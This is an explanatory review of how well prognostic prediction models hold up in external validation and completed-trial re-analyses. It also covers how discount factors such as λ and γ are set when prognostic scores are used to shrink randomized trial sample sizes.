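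Even the internal result would have reduced a trial's variance very little. If a model predicts remission for as many patients as actually remit, the correlation between prediction and outcome is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. A balanced accuracy of 0.60 then corresponds to a correlation of 0.20 and a variance reduction of 4%, and 0.54 to a reduction of less than 1%. A predicted probability would do somewhat better, because a yes-or-no prediction discards information. No sponsor would have made a trial smaller because of a balanced accuracy of 0.60, but one might have done so based on the 0.72 from the training patients, which corresponds to a 19% reduction.

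The move to another trial probably explains only part of the drop from 0.60 to 0.54. The cross-validated figure is the score of the best of 400 settings, with no outer layer of folds, so selection biases it upward. In the trial of older adults, 24 of the 99 patients remitted, which gives balanced accuracy a standard error of about 0.06, large enough for tuning to favor settings that scored well by chance. Chekroud and colleagues chose the settings by AUC but reported balanced accuracy, which would limit this bias. In the earlier abstract, models trained on a random half of a trial scored between 0.48 and 0.61 on the other half, barely better than models did on other trials, so they had learned little that held even for their own trial.

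Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations for the fall in performance: the patients may differ too much between trials, the trials may not have collected the right data or enough of it, and outcomes may depend on details of a trial that are the same for everyone in it and so cannot serve as predictors. They found little support for the first, since models did not transfer reliably even between the most similar trials. They conclude that researchers should be sceptical of any predictive model that has not been validated on an independent sample.

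Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024), in *The path toward generalizable clinical prediction models*, dispute that prediction in schizophrenia generalizes poorly. They attribute the poor results to the "peaking phenomenon", in which adding predictors to a small dataset first improves a model and then makes it worse. Using 18 placebo-controlled trials, 4,634 patients and 33 predictors, they combined several learning methods and reached an average balanced accuracy of 0.64, and 0.67 in trials that compared a drug with another active drug. By the same conversion, those figures correspond to variance reductions of about 8% and 12%. This is good evidence that five trials and 217 predictors were a poor test of what is possible. It doesn't show which change helped, because they used more trials, fewer predictors and a different method all at once.

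Neither study tested a prognostic score as a trial would use it. The models of Chekroud and colleagues used information about which patients had received the drug, and a prognostic score may not do so. Some of their accuracy may have come from that information.

### Reviews of published models

Larger reviews cover more models in less detail. Siontis, Tzoulaki and colleagues (2015), in *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent*, followed 127 newly published models and found an external validation for 32 of them. The median change in AUC from internal to external tests was −0.05. The AUC fell by at least 0.03 in 19 models and never rose by that much.

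*External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models* (Wessler, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) covers 2,030 external validations of 1,382 models. It expresses each change in discrimination as a share of the model's original discrimination above 0.5, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.74 counts as a 20% loss. The median loss was 11.1%, and the middle half of the results ranged from a 32.4% loss to a 2.7% gain. Clinicians on the research team graded how closely the validation patients resembled the development patients, using features such as entry criteria, recruitment setting and treatment era. The median loss was 3.7% for closely related populations, 9.0% for related ones and 17.2% for distantly related ones.

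These losses look modest, but a trial's saving depends on ρ², which falls faster than the C-statistic. Suppose that a score is normally distributed among patients who have the event and among those who do not, with the same standard deviation in both groups and means d standard deviations apart. If a share p of patients have the event, then

C = Φ(d/√2) and ρ² = p(1 − p)d² / (1 + p(1 − p)d²),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For modest values of d, both C − 0.5 and ρ are roughly proportional to d. A model that loses a fraction f of its discrimination above 0.5 therefore loses about the same fraction of its correlation and keeps only (1 − f)² of its variance reduction. When half of patients have the event, a C-statistic of 0.77 corresponds to a variance reduction of 21%, and 0.73, the median for external tests in the review by Wessler and colleagues, corresponds to 16%.

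The conversion is approximate. It assumes normally distributed scores and does not cover outcomes measured on a scale, where the same drop in model quality could affect ρ differently. It also treats p as fixed, although the event may be rarer in the trial than in the development data.

### Testing on trial patients

The Tufts group also ran its own validations, which are closer to a trial planner's situation. In *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022) used patient-level data from publicly available heart trials to test every published model for which a trial had the necessary variables. They tested 104 models in 158 pairings of model and trial. The median C-statistic fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in the trials. That would be a fall in ρ² from about 20% to 6% if half the patients had the event, and from about 8%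 to 2% if a tenth did.

| Test | Median loss of discrimination above 0.5 | Approximate loss of ρ² |
|---|---|---|
| Wessler and colleagues, closely related patients | 3.7% | 7% |
| Wessler and colleagues, related patients | 9.0% | 17% |
| Wessler and colleagues, distantly related patients | 17.2% | 31% |
| Gulati and colleagues, related trial patients | 30% | 51% |
| Gulati and colleagues, distantly related trial patients | 55% | 80% |

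Part of the difference between the two reviews comes from case mix, the variety of patients in a dataset. Trials exclude the healthiest and the sickest people, so the remaining patients are harder to tell apart. Gulati and colleagues used a model-based C-statistic to separate this effect from real errors in the models. This is the C-statistic a model would achieve in the new patients if all its predictions were exactly right, and it depends only on how widely the predictions are spread. For models of acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and related emergencies), the median C-statistic fell from 0.76 to 0.70, and the model-based value was 0.71, so almost all of the loss came from the narrower case mix. Case mix accounted for about half of the loss across all the models and about two-thirds among related pairings.

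A loss of performance caused by differences in case mix is partly excusable when judging whether a model is sound. It still matters to a trial planner, because the trial's entry criteria can cause a similar loss. The planner can estimate this part of the loss without outcome data by comparing the spread of predictions among patients who meet the trial's criteria with the spread among the development patients.

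Gulati and colleagues also found that calibration deteriorated, but this does not affect a trial. The models' median calibration slope was 0.64, so the predictions were usually too extreme. They judged that 91% of the models could lead doctors to harmful decisions at some risk threshold, and that correcting the intercept and slope would reduce this to 53%. A trial's regression makes that correction, so only the lost discrimination reduces the saving.

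### Gene-expression models

Studies of gene expression, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample, allow a cleaner comparison because researchers often have several datasets on the same disease. In *Wrapper Algorithms and their Performance Assessment on High-dimensional Molecular Data*, Bernau (2014) used eight breast cancer datasets to compare six algorithms for predicting survival. Bernau trained each algorithm on one dataset, tested it on each of the others, and compared the results with ordinary cross-validation within a single dataset. Cross-validation gave higher discrimination for every algorithm.

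It also ranked the algorithms differently, so a developer who uses cross-validation on one study to choose between, say, a ridge regression and a boosted model may not pick the one that performs best in the next study. Choosing the model by its results on whole left-out studies, as in the previous section's leave-one-study-out procedure, avoids this problem.

The gap between internal and external performance may close as more studies enter the training data. *Measuring the effect of inter-study variability on estimating prediction error* (2014) compared randomized cross-validation with testing on studies left out of training, for several phenotypes (observable conditions such as a type of disease). The gap was larger for phenotypes with few studies, and performance on left-out studies approached the cross-validated figure as the researchers added more studies to the training data. The researchers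 suggest using how quickly the two converge to judge when the training data are diverse enough. A developer with six or more studies could do the same for a prognostic score by training on two studies, then three, then four, and plotting the correlation in the studies left out. If the curve is still rising, more studies would probably help, and the cross-validated correlation is still too high to use for planning.

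### Models that held up

Some models lose little performance in external tests. The clearest example is the heart-failure study by Takada and colleagues, which left out each of 225 English general practices in turn. The simplest model, which used only age, sex, smoking and ethnicity, had an average C-statistic of 0.79 in the left-out practices. A model with eight predictors reached 0.81, as did one that also allowed for curved effects and interactions and had 66 coefficients. The 95% prediction interval for a new practice was 0.74 to 0.84 with four predictors and 0.76 to 0.85 with eight, so even at the lower limits the models would have ranked patients usefully.

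The heart-failure model transferred well but would still save a trial few participants. About 5% of people developed heart failure, and at that rate the formula above gives a variance reduction of about 6% for a C-statistic of 0.79, ignoring differences in follow-up time.

Takada and colleagues also compared models for predicting cardiovascular death in a stroke trial with 16,280 patients from 14 countries. A bootstrap test, which evaluates a model on repeated resamples of its own data, gave C-statistics between 0.65 and 0.70 and favoured the models with more predictors. Internal-external cross-validation showed that the extra predictors also made the C-statistic vary more from one part of the trial to another, which the bootstrap could not have revealed because it is an internal test.

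*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed six studies of medical imaging models and found lower external performance in all of them, though sometimes only slightly. A classifier of prostate scans from several centres fell from an AUC of 0.95 to 0.91, and another multicentre model fell from 92.3% accuracy to 91.1%. A third model's specificity (the proportion of people without the condition whom it correctly clears) fell from 94% to 70% when its developers tested it on older trauma patients, while its sensitivity did not change. These models detect something already present in the image, which is easier than predicting how a patient will fare over the next year.

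Results for depression fall between those for these cases and those for schizophrenia. *Generalizability of treatment outcome prediction* tested models across two antidepressant trials, one in the United States and one in Canada, with 363 patients in total. The best models combined clinical features with a brain-scan measure of how one region's activity relates to that of others, and they had moderate success in the trial they were not trained on.

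### Why some models transfer

The successful models differ from the failures first in how predictable their outcomes are. The people who developed heart failure had a median age of 75.5, compared with 60.6 for the others, so age alone gives a model most of the information it needs. The usual baseline data contain no comparably strong predictor of how a patient's psychotic symptoms will change over four weeks. When the true signal is weak, more of what a flexible model learns is noise, which inflates its internal score more. The proportional loss is therefore likely to be larger for diseases whose course is hard to predict, where the saving was small to begin with.

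Performance also holds up better when predictors are measured the same way everywhere. Age and sex mean the same in every practice, and the English practices record diagnoses in common coding systems. Gene-expression measurements, by contrast, are highly sensitive to laboratory conditions, so error in an independent dataset is larger than cross-validation suggests, according to Hornung, Causeur and Bernau. But a common scale is not enough, since all five schizophrenia trials used the PANSS and the models still failed.

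The number of training sources differed just as sharply. Each heart-failure model was trained on data from 224 practices, while Chekroud and colleagues trained theirs on one to four trials. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models for intensive care, reports that the AUC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 in outside data, and that this was common for models trained at a single centre. Pooling four antipsychotic trials brought no improvement, which seems to count against the idea that models trained on more sources hold up better. But four trials may be too few, since Hieronymus and colleagues did better with 18.

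A model's complexity matters mainly relative to the amount of data. Chekroud and colleagues had between 0.5 and 2.2 patients per predictor when they trained on single trials. Hieronymus and colleagues had 140 and got better results, even though they used an ensemble, which is more complex than an elastic net. In the heart-failure data, the model with 66 coefficients did not lower the average C-statistic, because nearly 44,000 cases supported it. But it was barely better than the eight-predictor model, so developers with a few hundred patients have little reason to start with a complex model.

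No study has varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed. Heart failure had a predictable outcome, uniform records and a huge dataset, whereas schizophrenia had only a uniform scale. A planner can use the four factors to judge which case a planned score more closely resembles, but the evidence is not enough to calculate how far its performance will fall in external tests.

### Biases in this literature

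Researchers validate only some models, and the validated ones are not typical. Wessler and colleagues found that 58% of the cardiovascular models had never been validated on outside data. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of 169 studies of AI for kidney disease, found 21 with an external test and 136 with no identifiable independent test of any kind. In the cardiovascular registry, models developed on larger samples, which reduce overfitting, were more likely to be validated later, so the average fall in performance probably looks smaller than it would across all published models. However, models that their developers had validated internally were less likely to get an external test, which is a selection effect in the other direction.

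Who runs the test also seems to matter. When developers reported an external validation in the same article as the model, the change in discrimination was 9.8 percentage points more favourable than in validations by unconnected authors. After adjustment for other study features, the difference was 5.5 points, and the confidence interval included zero (−0.8 to 11.9). Developers may choose more favourable datasets or leave out validations that went badly. Gulati and colleagues avoided this selection by reporting every pairing of model and dataset they could run, which probably partly explains why they found larger losses. Their trial data also came from older treatment eras, which would increase the losses for models developed later.

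External validation datasets are often small. The median validation in the review by Wessler and colleagues had 861 patients and 68 events. At that size, a C-statistic of 0.73 has a standard error of nearly 0.04, so sampling error alone would make repeated validations of one model look inconsistent. The most validated model, a score for the risk of heart surgery, had 94 validations with C-statistics from 0.48 to 0.90. Noise probably explains the extremes, but half of the results lay between 0.67 and 0.80, a wider spread than samples of the median size would produce. In *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues attribute this kind of variation to differences in patients, standard of care and the definitions of predictors, among other things.

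The reviews also measure the drop from the figure the developers published, which sometimes comes from the training patients. In those cases, the reported drop combines the optimism that nested cross-validation would have removed with the loss from moving to a new population. Of the studies here, only the schizophrenia and gene-expression work directly compares cross-validation with external tests. A planner with a nested cross-validation estimate should expect a smaller drop than the reviews report if the new patients are similar, but should still expect the full loss from a narrower case mix.

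## Re-analyses of completed trials

The test closest to the target trial itself is a re-analysis of a finished trial whose data were not used to develop the model. The analyst computes a score for each participant from the baseline records, runs the trial's regression with and without the score, and compares the two standard errors. This measures the gain in precision directly, under a real protocol with its own entry criteria, sites and visits, whereas a test on historical patients gives only a correlation from which the planner has to work out the gain.

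Unlike historical control data, a completed trial includes participants who took the drug, so the analyst can check how well a score trained on controls predicts outcomes under treatment. The investigators measured only what the protocol listed, so the model may have to work without some of its inputs. The protocol also names the covariates of the primary analysis, and the model's incremental variance reduction should be measured relative to adjustment for those covariates.

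The calculation is short:

realised variance reduction = 1 − (standard error with the score / standard error without it)².

The half-width of a 95% confidence interval is a fixed multiple of the standard error, so a reader can calculate the reduction in variance from published intervals. If the half-width falls from 2.00 to 1.80, the variance has fallen by 19%. One trial gives only a rough estimate, though. If a score correlates at 0.38 with the outcomes of 400 participants, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from 0.29 to 0.46, which means a variance reduction of 9% to 21%.

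### The DHA trial

Unlearn.AI's staff have re-analysed the DHA trial in Alzheimer's disease at least three times, with different models. For *Request for CHMP Qualification for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)*, the company pooled 6,919 patients from 21 studies, about a quarter of whom had mild cognitive impairment and the rest Alzheimer's disease. It trained two models on 70% of these data. One was a random forest, which averages many decision trees and predicts only the change in the ADAS-Cog 11 score over 18 months. The other was a deep-learning model that learns how all the variables change together from visit to visit. It simulates a patient's whole course, and the predicted change in score can be calculated from the simulations.

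The company ran the internal test on the 345 patients from the other 30% whose baseline cognition met the DHA trial's entry criteria and who had 18 months of scores. The correlation was 0.36 for the random forest and 0.43 for the deep-learning model, which implies variance reductions of 13% and 18%. In the trial, the half-width of the confidence interval for the drug's effect was 2.03 points without adjustment, 1.96 with the random forest's score and 1.88 with the deep-learning score, which correspond to variance reductions of about 7% and 14%. The reduction in the trial was therefore roughly half of what the internal test implied for the random forest, and about three quarters for the deep-learning model.

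Schuler and colleagues trained a similar random forest on the same 6,919 patients, with a cross-validated correlation of 0.44. The forest discussed here had a correlation of 0.36 in the matched held-out patients, and the trial's 7% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26. The estimate fell each time the test came closer to the target trial, as one would expect. However, chance could explain either drop, since the 95% interval around 0.36 runs from 0.26 to 0.45, and the two forests used different inputs.

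The choice of estimate made a large difference to the size of the trial that the company would have planned. Using 0.44, Schuler and colleagues calculated that 321 participants would be enough instead of 402. The submission to the EMA lowered its estimate of 0.36 by a tenth as a precaution and arrived at 361, a cut of 10%. If the score reduces the variance by 7%, as it did in the trial, the first plan has about 74% power and the second about 79%, against the intended 80%. The two calculations assume different standard deviations, dropout rates and target effects (2.25 points in one and 3.1 in the other), yet both sets of assumptions give 80% power with exactly the 402 people who took part, so neither shows how the DHA trial was actually planned.

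Missing inputs probably account for part of the shortfall. Unlearn.AI chose the model's 63 variables before checking what the DHA trial had recorded, and seven were missing, including amyloid status and a delayed word-recall test. For the random forest, the company replaced each missing value with the average from the training data, so those variables could not distinguish one participant from another. A sponsor would have the same problem if the model were fixed before the protocol was final.

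The company also tested the smaller sample sizes by repeating the analysis with 361 participants for the random forest and 343 for the deep-learning model. On the ADAS-Cog 11, the half-widths were 2.05 and 2.04, nearly the same as the 2.03 of the unadjusted full trial. On the second outcome, a rating of dementia severity, they were 0.69 and 0.70, compared with 0.66 for the unadjusted full trial. The scores predicted that outcome less well. In the full trial, the random forest had not narrowed the interval, and the deep-learning model had lowered the variance by only about 6%. A trial whose sample size is reduced based on one endpoint therefore loses power on the others. The submission recommends repeating the sample-size calculation for every endpoint that matters and using the largest result.

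All of these comparisons are against an unadjusted analysis. Adding the random forest's score to a regression that already included Schuler and colleagues' 37 covariates removed only about 3% of the remaining variance on the ADAS-Cog 11, and no measurable amount on the dementia rating. The covariates reduced the half-width from 0.65 to 0.54, and adding the score left it at 0.54.

### Repeated measures in Alzheimer's disease and ALS

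These analyses compare outcomes at one visit, 18 months after the start, and ignore the visits in between. Many sponsors instead use a mixed model for repeated measures (MMRM), which analyses all the visits together. It estimates a separate treatment effect at each visit and how strongly a participant's outcomes at different visits are correlated. If someone leaves after six months, the model still uses their earlier results as information about their likely later outcomes.

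Ross and colleagues combined this model with prognostic scores. Each participant gets one score per planned visit, and all the scores are computed from baseline data, so they are still baseline covariates. The regression estimates a separate slope for each score at each visit. The earlier deep-learning model could predict only at three-month intervals, which limited it to trials with a matching schedule. Its successor, a neural Boltzmann machine, can predict at any time.

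When participants drop out, an MMRM that allows any pattern of correlation between visits has a lower variance than a final-visit regression that uses only the completers. If everyone completed the trial, the two would give the same estimate at the final visit. No closed formula exists for the MMRM's sample size, so Ross and colleagues suggest simulating the trial or using the ordinary PROCOVA formula as a cautious approximation.

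In both completed trials, the new model predicted at least as well as it had in the matched historical patients, which the random forest had not done. By the squared-correlation rule, its correlations of 0.38 in the DHA trial and 0.41 in the ALS trial would reduce the variance by about 14% and 17%. Ross and colleagues conclude that both trials could have reached the same or better results with fewer participants. Their comparison was again with an unadjusted analysis, so a sponsor who would have adjusted for the baseline value of the outcome anyway should expect a smaller gain.

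### Two outcomes from one diabetes trial

Novo Nordisk's trial NN9068-4229 enrolled 420 people with type 2 diabetes whose blood glucose was still too high on tablets. One arm received insulin glargine, and the other received IDegLira, which combines a different insulin with a second glucose-lowering drug. The main outcome was the change in HbA1c over 26 weeks. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average glucose over the preceding months.

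Liao, Højbjerre-Frandsen and colleagues (2023), in *Prognostic Adjustment with Efficient Estimators to Unbiasedly Leverage Historical Data*, trained a prognostic score on 3,311 people who had taken insulin glargine in the company's earlier trials. These patients matched those in the new trial unusually well. Both groups had never used insulin before, the averages of their continuous covariates were similar, and every value in the new trial lay within the historical range. A super learner used 20-fold cross-validation to compare linear models with random forests, boosted trees and other methods, and selected a linear model.

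The score correlated at 0.75 with the outcome in the control arm and at 0.62 in the treatment arm. A planner who had data only from control patients would have expected a variance reduction of 57%. The formula for equal arms uses the square of the average correlation, which gives 47%.

The realised gains were smaller again, and most of them came from adjusting for the covariates directly rather than from the score. Linear regression on all the available covariates lowered the variance by 33% compared with no adjustment. Adding the score to the regression changed nothing, because the score was a linear function of those covariates. Targeted maximum likelihood estimation, which Liao and colleagues also used, lowered the variance by 39% without the score and 43% with it, so adding the score removed about 7% of the remaining variance.

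The comparison leaves out the analysis a sponsor would be most likely to choose, a linear regression on the score with at most a few covariates. It might well have done better than the linear regression on all the covariates. When Liao and colleagues drew 50 participants at random from each arm, ten times over, the regression on all the covariates had a variance about 20% higher than no adjustment, presumably because it had so many slopes to estimate from 100 people. The score also helped targeted maximum likelihood more in these small samples, reducing the variance by 23%. This fits the theory in the same paper. In a large trial the method can learn the relation between covariates and outcome from the participants themselves, so a score from historical data helps mainly when the trial is small.

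Liao and colleagues list standard errors between 0.145 and 0.192, which are implausibly large compared with the trial's original analysis unless they are really the half-widths of confidence intervals. The original analysis, which adjusted for three covariates (baseline HbA1c, region and previous tablets), gave a 95% confidence interval from −0.48 to −0.20, so its half-width was 0.14 and its standard error about 0.07. The percentages above hold in either case because they depend only on ratios. The original analysis was also at least as precise as the best of the re-analyses in either case, though different handling of missing data may explain some of that.

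Højbjerre-Frandsen and colleagues used the same trial for a second outcome, the number of episodes of low blood glucose. They trained on about 2,286 people on insulin glargine, and the super learner again chose a linear method, the lasso. The score's correlation with the outcome was 0.51 in the control arm and almost a third lower, 0.35, under the new drug. Adding the score to a regression that adjusted for region and time on treatment lowered the standard error of the rate ratio from 0.123 to 0.113, a variance reduction of 16%. This is a fairer test than a comparison with no adjustment, but the regression without the score included none of the patients' clinical measurements. Adding a few of them directly might have achieved much of the same gain.

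Højbjerre-Frandsen and colleagues estimated that the prognostic score raised power by only about 2.5 percentage points, or 11.5% in relative terms, which implies that the trial had only about a one in five chance of detecting the difference without it. The estimated rate ratio was 0.91, and the trial was planned around HbA1c and was too small to distinguish that ratio from 1 with or without the score.

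### The results side by side

A reduction marked "implied" in the table is the square of the correlation in the trial. The others come from the standard errors or confidence intervals.

| Trial, outcome and method | Development data | Internal test | Correlation in the finished trial | Variance reduction against no adjustment | Further reduction beyond covariates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHA, cognition, random forest | 70% of 6,919 patients | 0.36 in 345 matched held-out patients | – | 7% | – |
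| DHA, cognition, deep learning | 70% of 6,919 patients | 0.43 in the same 345 | – | 14% | – |
| DHA, cognition, random forest plus 37 covariates | 6,919 patients | 0.44 by cross-validation | – | 30% | 3% |
| DHA, cognition, neural Boltzmann machine | Pooled trials and cohorts | 0.27 in matched patients | 0.38 | 14% (implied) | – |
| ALS, neural Boltzmann machine | PRO-ACT database without the trial's participants | 0.39 in matched patients | 0.41 | 17% (implied) | – |
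| Diabetes, HbA1c, linear regression with all covariates | 3,311 patients | 20-fold cross-validation, no correlation given | 0.75 control, 0.62 treated | 33% | None |
| Diabetes, HbA1c, targeted maximum likelihood | 3,311 patients | As above | As above | 43% | 7% |
| Diabetes, low-glucose episodes, lasso | About 2,286 patients | – | 0.51 control, 0.35 treated | – | 16% |

The eight rows cover only three trials. The four DHA results share one set of participants and largely the same historical databases, and the two diabetes outcomes come from the same 419 people. The last column, which matters most to a sponsor, is half empty.

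### What ordinary covariates achieve

To judge the fifth column, a planner needs to know how much variance an ordinary adjustment removes in an ordinary trial. Shao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking covariate-adjustment strategies for randomized clinical trials*, measured this in 50 completed trials with public patient-level data on 29,094 people. Many trials had several outcomes or more than two arms, which gave 574 pairs of treatment and outcome. For each pair, they compared the unadjusted analysis with 18 adjusted ones, combining six statistical methods with three ways of choosing covariates. The most cautious choice was a short list that a protocol could specify in advance: the baseline value of the outcome, the factors used to stratify the randomization, age, sex and weight.

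The median variance reduction was 13.3% for continuous outcomes and 4.6% for binary ones. None of these analyses used historical data or required a model to be built or validated beforehand. For binary outcomes, plain ANCOVA with the short list of covariates reduced variance by an average of 10.6%, more than double the overall median of 4.6%, so some trials must have had much larger reductions than most.

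The 13.3% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36 between the outcome and the best linear combination of covariates, so a score with that correlation would do no better than the typical covariates it might replace. By the handbook's formula for incremental reduction, a score needs a correlation of about 0.47 to make a trial with typical covariates a further 10% smaller. In the DHA trial, the deep-learning score's 14% is about what a typical trial gets from measurements it already has. The correlations in the diabetes trial are far above 0.47, but its ordinary covariates were so informative that the score added little.

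Shao and colleagues also counted how often adjustment changed whether a comparison was statistically significant. For continuous outcomes, an ANCOVA with all covariates made 17% of the non-significant comparisons significant and 4% of the significant ones non-significant. With the short list of covariates, the figures were 6% and 2%. The true effects in these trials are unknown, so some of the newly significant results may be wrong, and some of those that lost significance may have been due to chance baseline imbalance.

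Two of the six methods used machine learning to predict outcomes, and neither did better than simple regression. They did worse in trials with fewer than about 100 participants, and about as well, but seldom better, in larger ones. Shao and colleagues also tried nine learning algorithms one at a time and found that only three had a positive median gain. They suggest that the relation between covariates and outcomes in trials is often close to linear. The super learner's selection of linear methods for both diabetes outcomes is consistent with this.

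The learning algorithms in the benchmark ran with default settings and had only the trial's own participants to learn from, whereas a prognostic model can learn a complicated relation from thousands of past patients. The benchmark therefore doesn't settle how well prognostic scores work, but it does show the gain a score has to beat. Even for that purpose it has limits, because public trials may differ from the industry trials where sponsors would use a score, the 574 pairs overlap heavily, and a single trial's covariates may remove much more or less variance than the median. In the DHA trial, the 37 covariates removed 27% of the variance, twice the benchmark's 13.3%. A planner can use 13.3% as a first check on a claimed gain and then run the planned regression without the score.

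### What a finished trial cannot show

Researchers chose each of these trials after it had ended, when its data were available and its results known. Suppose a score has a true correlation of 0.30 with the outcome, which would reduce the required sample size by 9%, and its developers try it on five similar trials of 400 people. The highest of the five measured correlations will be about 0.35 on average, which implies a reduction of more than 12%. If the score also works better in some trials than in others, the highest correlation will overstate its usual performance by even more. Nothing in the published re-analyses suggests that developers selected trials this way, but readers cannot rule it out. Gulati and colleagues avoided the problem by reporting every pairing of model and trial, and a developer with access to several finished trials could do the same.

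*Developers testing their own models.* Unlearn.AI's staff built the scores for the Alzheimer's and ALS trials and ran the re-analyses. Novo Nordisk's staff took part in both analyses of its diabetes trial, and Alejandro Schuler, who helped develop the method at Unlearn.AI, co-authored both. Developers' own validations of cardiovascular models also tended to report better performance than validations by unconnected researchers. Schuler and colleagues rightly fitted their random forest before examining the DHA data, but that precaution does not cover the choice of which model, outcome and comparison to publish. The strongest evidence of this kind would come from an outside statistician who receives a frozen model, runs an analysis written down in advance and publishes the result whatever it is.

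*Participants who dropped out.* In its submission to the EMA, Unlearn.AI left out everyone who did not complete the DHA trial. The trial's sample-size calculation allowed for 30% dropout, so many people may have been missing. Randomization makes the arms comparable at the start, but the people who remain at 18 months may differ between arms, for instance if side effects drive frailer patients out of one arm. The measured variance reduction also applies only to those who stayed. The primary analysis of a confirmatory trial normally has to account for everyone randomized, including people whose outcomes the statistician must impute or model, and the score may predict those outcomes better or worse than it predicts the outcomes of people who stayed.

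The internal test had the same gap, because all 345 matched patients had scores through 18 months. It used completers in the historical data to predict the result for completers in the trial, so even perfect agreement would have given no information about participants who left early. The benchmark also excluded participants with missing outcomes. The mixed model that Ross and colleagues used is better because it keeps the early results of people who leave. But it assumes that the trial's data capture whatever made them leave, which is doubtful for someone who left because of a sudden decline between visits.

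A re-analysis compares estimated standard errors, but it cannot measure accuracy because the drug's true effect is unknown. In the DHA trial, the estimated effect on the ADAS-Cog 11 was −0.10 without adjustment, 0.58 with the 37 covariates, and 0.56 with the covariates and the score. All three estimates lie well within one another's confidence intervals, and random imbalances between the arms can produce shifts of this size. Only a simulation, where the analyst sets the true effect, can show that the narrower interval is also closer to the truth. A single re-analysis also cannot check the type I error rate.

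Because care changes, a model that performs well on an old trial may still predict poorly for today's patients. The DHA trial's results, for example, appeared in 2010, well before lecanemab and donanemab came into use. A more recent trial better represents the next one, but sponsors are least willing to share data from recent trials. Companies can re-analyse their own latest trials, as Novo Nordisk did, whereas outside researchers rarely have that access.

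## Discounting the measured gain when setting the sample size

The correlation between score and outcome is measured in past patients, so the planner has to decide how much of it to expect in future ones. Cross-validation tends to overestimate the correlation when developers tune the model on the same folds, and the correlation usually falls further in outside data. In the DHA trial, a random forest reduced variance by about half as much as its internal test implied. PROCOVA allows for such losses with two factors that the planner sets by judgement. Unlearn.AI changed its advice on how to set them while the EMA was reviewing the method.

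### How the two factors enter the calculation

The deflation factor λ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the measured correlation. The inflation factor γ is a number of 1 or more that multiplies the estimated standard deviation of the outcome. *Request for CHMP Qualification for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* defines a separate pair for each arm, although the calculation starts from the control patients' figures in both. If the arms are of equal size and share the same factors, the trial needs

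n = γ² × (1 − λ²ρ²) × n₀

participants, where ρ is the measured correlation and n₀ is the size of the trial without adjustment.

Both factors enter the sample size calculation as squares. Multiplying the correlation by λ multiplies the expected gain by λ², so a λ of 0.9 keeps 81% of the gain and a λ of 0.5 keeps only 25%. If a trial needs 400 participants without adjustment, then at a correlation of 0.5 it needs 300 with no discount, 319 with λ = 0.9, and 375 with λ = 0.5.

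The second factor, γ, changes the sample size more than the first and has less to do with the score. Setting γ at 1.1 on top of λ = 0.9 raises the required sample size from 319 participants to 386. The unadjusted trial would then need 484, so the score's proportional saving stays the same. γ allows for the risk, present in every trial, that outcomes will vary more than expected. For the DHA trial, Unlearn.AI left γ at 1.0 and used a standard deviation of 9.1 points for the 18-month change in the cognitive score, whereas Schuler and colleagues had estimated it at nearly 8 from largely the same databases. That difference alone changes the required sample size by about 30%, which is more than either group expected its score to save.

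A planner should also take ρ and σ from the same patients. During the public consultation, the International Society for Clinical Biostatistics objected that the squared correlation depends on how widely the scores vary among the people a trial recruits (EMA, *Submission of comments on Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™) with responses*, 2022). In the earlier example, the trial's entry criteria halve the variance of a score that explains 25% of the variance in a mixed historical population. The correlation falls from 0.50 to 0.38, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.76, but the variance left after adjustment, which determines the size of the adjusted trial, is the same in both populations. A planner who took both ρ and σ from the mixed population would therefore get the right number of participants with no discount. Combining the mixed population's ρ with the narrower population's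 σ would make the trial an eighth too small.

*Designing efficient randomized trials* (Schuler, 2021) gives a sample-size formula that takes the outcome's variance and the variance remaining after adjustment as separate inputs. The planner can therefore apply the discount directly to the remaining variance, which rises only when the model predicts less well.

### The rules put to the European regulator

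For the DHA trial, Unlearn.AI set λ at 0.9 in both arms. The EMA's committee noted that the company had given no clear rationale, and the company then proposed to tie λ to the amount of validation. The value could be close to 1 after extensive tests on external datasets. If developers had built and validated the model on the same data, λ could be about 0.5, or the sponsor could decide not to use PROCOVA.

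The handbook that followed, quoted in *Response to EMA Qualification Advice List of Issues Dated 2 December 2021*, gives a narrower range.

| Evidence for the model | λ | Participants instead of 400, if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar correlations in the training data and in two or more matching out-of-sample datasets | 0.95 | 310 |
| Similar correlations in the training data and in one matching out-of-sample dataset | 0.90 | 319 |
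| Development and validation on the same data (first proposal) | 0.50 | 375 |
| No out-of-sample dataset (handbook) | PROCOVA not recommended | 400 |

The handbook then recommends sensitivity analyses that lower λ by about 0.05 for each of three conditions: the standard of care has changed since the validation data were collected, important inputs are missing more often in the trial, or the score includes a biomarker that identifies who will respond to the drug. The biomarker mainly weakens the correlation among treated patients, so the handbook suggests lowering λ for this condition only in the treatment arm. If all three conditions apply to a model with one matching dataset, λ falls to 0.80 in the control arm and 0.75 in the treatment arm, and the example trial needs 340 participants instead of 319.

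Lowering λ by 0.05 seems a small adjustment for what it has to cover. Going from 0.90 to 0.85 adds nine participants to the example trial, but a new standard treatment could change which patients decline and leave the score nearly useless. Judging by the reviews of cardiovascular models, a λ of 0.90 allows for about the median loss when a model moves to a related population, and the losses on trial patients were several times larger. The handbook applies λ to a correlation that already comes from outside data, which makes 0.90 easier to defend, but a planner who applied it to an internal estimate would discount too little about half the time.

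In the re-analyses of finished trials, the λ that would have been exactly right is the correlation in the trial divided by the correlation in the matched historical patients. For the DHA trial it was about 0.72 for the random forest and 0.88 for the first deep-learning model. For the later model of Ross and colleagues it was 1.41 and 1.03 on the two DHA outcomes and 1.05 in the ALS trial. So 0.9 was too high in two of the five comparisons and lower than necessary in the other three. All five come from just two trials, and sampling error could account for much of the spread, so they are not enough to determine the best value for λ.

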